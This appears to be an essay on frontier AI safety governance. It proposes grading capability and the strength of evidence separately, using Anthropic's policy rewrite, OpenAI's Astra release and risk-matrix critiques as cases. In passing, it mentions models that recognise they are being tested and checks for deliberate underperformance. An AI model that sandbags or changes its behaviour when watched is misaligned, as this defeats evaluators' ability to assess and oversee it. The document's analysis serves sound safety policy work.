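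Suppose a model solves 95 percent of tasks at difficulty 1, 70 percent at difficulty 2, 30 percent at difficulty 3, 10 percent at difficulty 4 and none at difficulty 5. Its capability level is 4 if the cut-off is 10 percent, but halfway between 2 and 3 if the cut-off is 50 percent. The lower cut-off suits threats where attackers can try many times, and the higher one suits those where a single failure would ruin the attempt.

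Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information. The number doesn't show how much testing was done, for example. If testers made only ten attempts at difficulty 4, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all ten about 35 percent of the time and get a lower level. The difficulty of the tasks may also be uncertain. In a similar set of cybersecurity tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. A level found this way still needs a separate grade for evidence.

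### An evidence ladder

The ladder below combines these ideas. It grades the evidence for each claim from 0 to 4.

| Grade | Evidence that a model has a capability | Evidence that a model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no relevant tests | no relevant tests |
| 1 | high scores on general benchmarks, with no check for leaked answers | a few failures, or refusals counted as failures |
| 2 | clean successes on written questions about the dangerous task | many failures on written questions that stronger models can answer |
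| 3 | clean successes at a bottleneck skill, in enough attempts to support the claimed success rate | failures at a bottleneck skill by a version that seldom refuses, with good tools and a budget beyond which scores stop rising |
| 4 | clean successes in a realistic setting, reproduced by an independent team | no dangerous effect in a realistic trial large enough to detect one, with checks for deliberate underperformance and a review by outside critics |

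When the claim is that a model has a capability, the best single piece of evidence sets the grade, because later failures don't undo a clean success. If the claim is that the model lacks the capability, the weakest part of the evidence should set the grade, because one untested way of bringing out the ability leaves the question open.

The grade also depends on the exact claim. The evidence on Model A gets a 3 for the claim that it is skilled at finding faults in laboratory procedures, but no more than a 2 for the claim that it could help a novice make a weapon, because nobody has tested that. If Model B's three successes were clean, they could earn a 3 for the claim that it sometimes finds the fault, but not for the claim that it does so reliably.

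Assessors would disagree about how much elicitation is enough. AISI found that performance in its simulated cyberattacks did not level off with more elicitation, so a strict assessor would never give a 3 to evidence that a model lacks that capability. Another assessor might accept tests run on a larger budget than any likely attacker could afford.

Assessors would also disagree about models that recognise tests. One outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being tested. An assessor persuaded by Knecht and colleagues might lower the grade only if the model showed signs of having changed its behaviour.

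Realistic trials also leave room for disagreement. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Others took the results of Hong and colleagues as reassurance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27 percent of participants with access to AI models to finish the core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40 percent. The actual figure was 5.2 percent. Afterwards, 65 respondents reconsidered the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

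An old model's success at a task is usually good evidence about its successor, but a failure is not. AgentStripes ratings expire with each new release, and under that rule the 2025 trial would no longer count as evidence about 2026 models. A more lenient assessor might still give it some weight, as the forecasters did when they expected only 7 percent of participants with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues think newer models could help more than the 2025 models did.

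## How can two scores lead to one decision?

A company that has scored both a model's capability and the evidence for it still has to choose one course of action. It must decide whether to release the model and whether to turn on the filters that block weapons questions. People who prefer a single label doubt that two scores can settle these choices as reliably as one.

### The case for one label

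Many people have to cooperate to put a safeguard in place, and most of them have other work to do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) how the company worked to stop jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Engineers had to build filters into the company's production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies used the same filters. Many of these people had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something much like its old policy, which made ASL-3 a goal everyone in the company knew about.

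A rating of "High capability, weak evidence" would have given each of those people a reason to delay the work. Decision-makers treat low confidence as a reason not to act, as President Bush did with the Syrian reactor.

A label with fixed consequences also lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its word. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, that tiers force companies to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and what they will do about them. They expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which are also the most dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that outsiders saw the purpose of Anthropic's safety levels as forcing the company to do what it had promised or admit that it hadn't.

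Strong evidence also takes a long time to gather. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 and kept looking for better evidence about biological weapons, partly by supporting a long laboratory trial. In February 2026 it called the results ambiguous and said that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A company that waited for strong evidence before adding safeguards would have left one model after another without them.

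On this view, a label is an instruction to build safeguards, and it doesn't have to show how much anyone knows as long as the safeguards are built in time.

### When the label becomes expensive

Anthropic's experience supports this case at ASL-3 but not at the levels above it. The company wrote in February 2026 that its pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high.

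Within the company, Anthropic dealt with the doubt by applying the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the doubt was a bigger problem there, and Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can turn on its own filters because of a precautionary label, but outsiders who are asked to do something burdensome will want to know what evidence supports the label.

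The requirements at the higher levels were also much harder to meet. Many people understood them to include protection against theft by governments, and a report from the research organisation RAND had called its top security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to reach that kind of protection soon without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have done Anthropic great harm. He felt strong pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

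In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report the same argument as one of Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Its other justification was that a developer that paused alone might fall behind less careful competitors.

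Karnofsky works for Anthropic and wanted the change, so he isn't neutral. But the pressure he describes reflects badly on his employer, which makes his account easier to believe. Still, it is one person's report of how the work felt, and he gives no example of a wrong rating.

The two levels differ mostly in how demanding their safeguards are. Anthropic was able to implement the ASL-3 safeguards and adopted them before it knew whether they were necessary. It could not have met the requirements that the next levels seemed to impose, so the people assigning the label felt pressure to withhold it. A single label is therefore hard to argue away only while the company can meet the requirements that come with it.

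### Karnofsky's solution and its critics

Karnofsky thinks the old policy used one set of thresholds to recommend what the whole industry should do, organise public risk assessments, and push Anthropic to improve its safeguards. The new policy handles these jobs separately, through industry-wide recommendations, Risk Reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. He expects staff to be more honest in a Risk Report if no conclusion in it automatically leads to a pause.

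A commenter called aysja objected under Karnofsky's post that if the threat of a pause created pressure to misstate the risk, that should call Anthropic's ability to govern itself into question. Dropping the threat removes the reason to pretend a model is safe, but it also leaves the company free to release an unsafe one. Aysja also thought that the difficulty of measuring danger was a poor reason to give up red lines, because a company that can't measure the danger doesn't know whether it is acting safely. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not orders from executives. He also denied that a stricter commitment is always less reckless.

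Others were angrier about the broken commitment than about the new rules. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But according to Mowshowitz, Habryka also called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held the company accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz mainly objects to who judges the new "strong arguments" for safety. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes of Anthropic, and he points out that a finished model has no fixed check to pass before release.

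Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they preferred. They still worry that the company will be assessing its own risks, and that a report of unacceptable risk won't cause as much alarm as a pause would.

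Karnofsky reasonably thinks that a ruinous consequence distorts the finding that triggers it, but his critics object, just as reasonably, that findings without consequences restrain nobody. A company could avoid both problems by publishing its findings, including how strong the evidence is, and committing in advance to a rule that assigns one action to each finding. The actions would have to become more demanding in steps that the company can bear.

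Another way to fill the gap is to add more capability levels. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that companies make many decisions in the grey area before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. An intermediate level would give that area a name. But it could include both a model that thorough tests had placed just below the threshold and one that might be far above it, and those models need different treatment.

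### One action for each pair of scores

The table below is an illustration, and no company uses it. The row is the highest capability level that is a serious possibility given the results. The column is a grade for the evidence that the model belongs in that row, and an assessor could take this grade from an evidence ladder. "High safeguards" and "Critical safeguards" mean whatever a company's framework requires at those levels.

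| Capability | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | hold the release; finish the missing tests within 30 days | release with ordinary safeguards; retest within six months | release with ordinary safeguards; retest when the model or its tools change |
| High | release only with High safeguards; run better tests within 90 days | release only with High safeguards; retest within six months | release only with High safeguards; retest when the model or its tools change |
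| Critical | Critical safeguards on all work; no release; run better tests within 30 days | Critical safeguards on all work; vetted testers only; run better tests within 60 days | Critical safeguards on all work; wider release once outsiders confirm that the safeguards hold |

The capability score determines the safeguards, and the evidence score determines what the company does next. Weaker evidence never leads to lighter safeguards. This addresses the main worry of people who want one label, which is that someone could use "low confidence" as a reason to leave safeguards off.

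In the bottom row, stronger evidence of danger allows a wider release because a company can check whether its safeguards will withstand an ability only after measuring it. In the top row, weak evidence delays the release because a mistake there would put a dangerous model on the market with no special protection. A company that doesn't want to wait could add High safeguards and release the model on the terms of the row below.

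Caputo and colleagues propose a related rule for borderline cases. They would add a safety buffer below each threshold, widen it as measurement error grows, and require more evidence to shrink it at higher tiers. Suppose the High level corresponds to a score of 60. If the tests are accurate to within 5 points, High safeguards start at 55. If they are accurate only to within 20, the safeguards start at 40. A model that scores 50 would need them in the second case but not in the first. If a company published only the word "High", readers could not tell whether the model had reached 60 or had scored lower and fallen within the buffer.

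### An untested model and Astra

Nobody has tested Model E, so no evidence rules out the highest capability level, and the model goes into the cell for Critical capability and weak evidence. Its developer has to protect all work on it, can't release it, and has 30 days to run tests. If those tests rule out Critical and give moderate evidence of High, the developer may release Model E with High safeguards. A small model isn't untested in the same sense if it does worse on every general benchmark than a model the company has already cleared. That comparison is evidence about its capability, and treating it like Model E would be far too strict.

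Astra started in the same cell of the table. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The table would have required Critical safeguards, no release and better tests by 6 September. OpenAI's response was close to this, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow development until it had the right safeguards.

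On 18 August, OpenAI reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. This sounds a little firmer than "cannot rule out", but readers couldn't tell whether the tests had improved or only the wording had changed. OpenAI could have used an evidence grade to show that the finding was still weak.

By 1 September, 25 days after the first finding, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. Its experts had watched the model break into real software, but outside tests had given mixed results, so an assessor could reasonably call the evidence either moderate or strong. Only vetted testers could have used Astra if the evidence was rated moderate, whereas a strong rating would have let OpenAI release it more widely once outsiders had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

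Two days later, OpenAI took a middle course, releasing the model but limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group.

### Why weak evidence needs a deadline

Without a deadline, a company could leave a model in the High row on weak evidence indefinitely. The safeguards are the same in all three columns of that row, so the company would have little reason to pay for better tests, which might only bring bad news. Meanwhile, the filters would keep blocking legitimate users. Strict safeguards are also easier to accept when they last 30 or 90 days, which makes it easier for a company to admit that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

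The deadline must apply to running the tests, not to reaching a verdict. Anthropic still had ambiguous results in biology nine months after it adopted ASL-3, and a rule that required a verdict would have pushed it to invent one. A company should therefore list the tests it will run by the deadline. If it runs them and the evidence is still weak, an outside reviewer can decide whether any useful test remains. If none does, the model is like Model F, where no available test could reduce the remaining doubt, and the safeguards should stay. If the company misses the deadline without a good reason, the rule could require that the release be suspended or that someone else run the tests.

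The right length depends on the field. OpenAI needed 25 days to improve its evidence on hacking, where a model can show its skill by breaking into a program. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, so 30 days would be too short for a similar study. Ninety days might be just enough if the researchers had everything ready in advance.

A deadline doesn't remove the pressure that Karnofsky described, and with two scores a company can skew two judgments instead of one. Phasing in safeguards in smaller steps helps somewhat. Suppose the safeguards for a dangerous model cost 100 units. If they all start at once, an assessor who skews one judgment saves the company 100 units. If they start in three steps of 20, 30 and 50 units, skewing one judgment saves at most 50.

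Having someone outside the company grade the evidence would help more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review developers' safety arguments until governments do. Karnofsky warns that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the organisations that could do the reviews, and some may become major donors to them.

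### Cox's objections to risk matrices

A table like this one resembles a risk matrix of likelihood and severity. In a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such grids can mislead their users. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks share a cell.

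Two models in the same cell of the ratings table get the same treatment even if their expected losses are very different. Suppose a Critical model would cause a loss of 100 units without safeguards. Two models are in the cell for Critical capability and weak evidence, but one has a 5 percent chance of being Critical and the other has a 60 percent chance. If both are otherwise harmless, their expected losses without safeguards are 5 and 60 units.

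Cox also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that scores 0.4 on each scale is low on both, and its expected harm is 0.16. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.6 gets a worse rating because its severity is high, but its expected harm is only 0.06. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when severe hazards tend to be rare, as they often are.

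The illustrative table also gives lighter safeguards to a model that is certainly High than to one with a 5 percent chance of being Critical, even though the first model's expected loss is 10, twice that of the second. Careful experts can make the same mistake. To show what a matrix might look like, Caputo and colleagues suggest that society might accept an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm, but reject a 95 percent chance of the first and a 5 percent chance of the second. If expected harm is what matters, these four judgments are consistent only when the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the accepted 1 percent chance carries about ten times the expected harm of the rejected 95 percent chance.

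One reply is that the table is meant to trigger an action, not to rank models. The model with a 5 percent chance gets Critical safeguards because tests may soon show that it is harmless or extremely dangerous, and the deadline limits how long the company keeps those safeguards without an answer. This reply addresses the reversed ranking fairly well. It is less helpful with coarse cells, since a company with two models in one cell and a single team of testers still has to decide which to test first. To decide, the company needs its assessors' probabilities and the likely value of each test, so it should record both with the grades.

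Cox's complaint about subjective categories is harder to answer, as the September finding on Astra shows. Caputo and colleagues would tie every category to numbers where they can, which they think might work in cybersecurity, and use carefully chosen scenarios where the error bars are too wide. A company could also agree to use the stricter cell whenever its assessors disagree. Cox advised people to use matrices cautiously and to explain the judgments built into them, which a company could do by publishing its reasons with each grade.

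### What the law requires

Under the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to society, are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their assessment, later improvements in the model, and the chance that safeguards fail. In their report to the EU's AI Office, they justify the decision, detail the margin, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

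The code doesn't set the size of the margin or require a separate grade for evidence. It requires signatories to publish a summary of the report only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see how large the margin was.

California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require a safety margin or a statement of confidence, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly presented a precautionary designation as a proven capability might break that rule, but one that published "High"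 without mentioning its doubts probably wouldn't.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53, a California law, and the European code require companies to report. But Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy, partly because SB 53 has its own definition of catastrophic risk. A reader may therefore need two documents to find out how dangerous Anthropic thinks one model is, and neither SB 53 nor the European code requires an evidence grade in either document.
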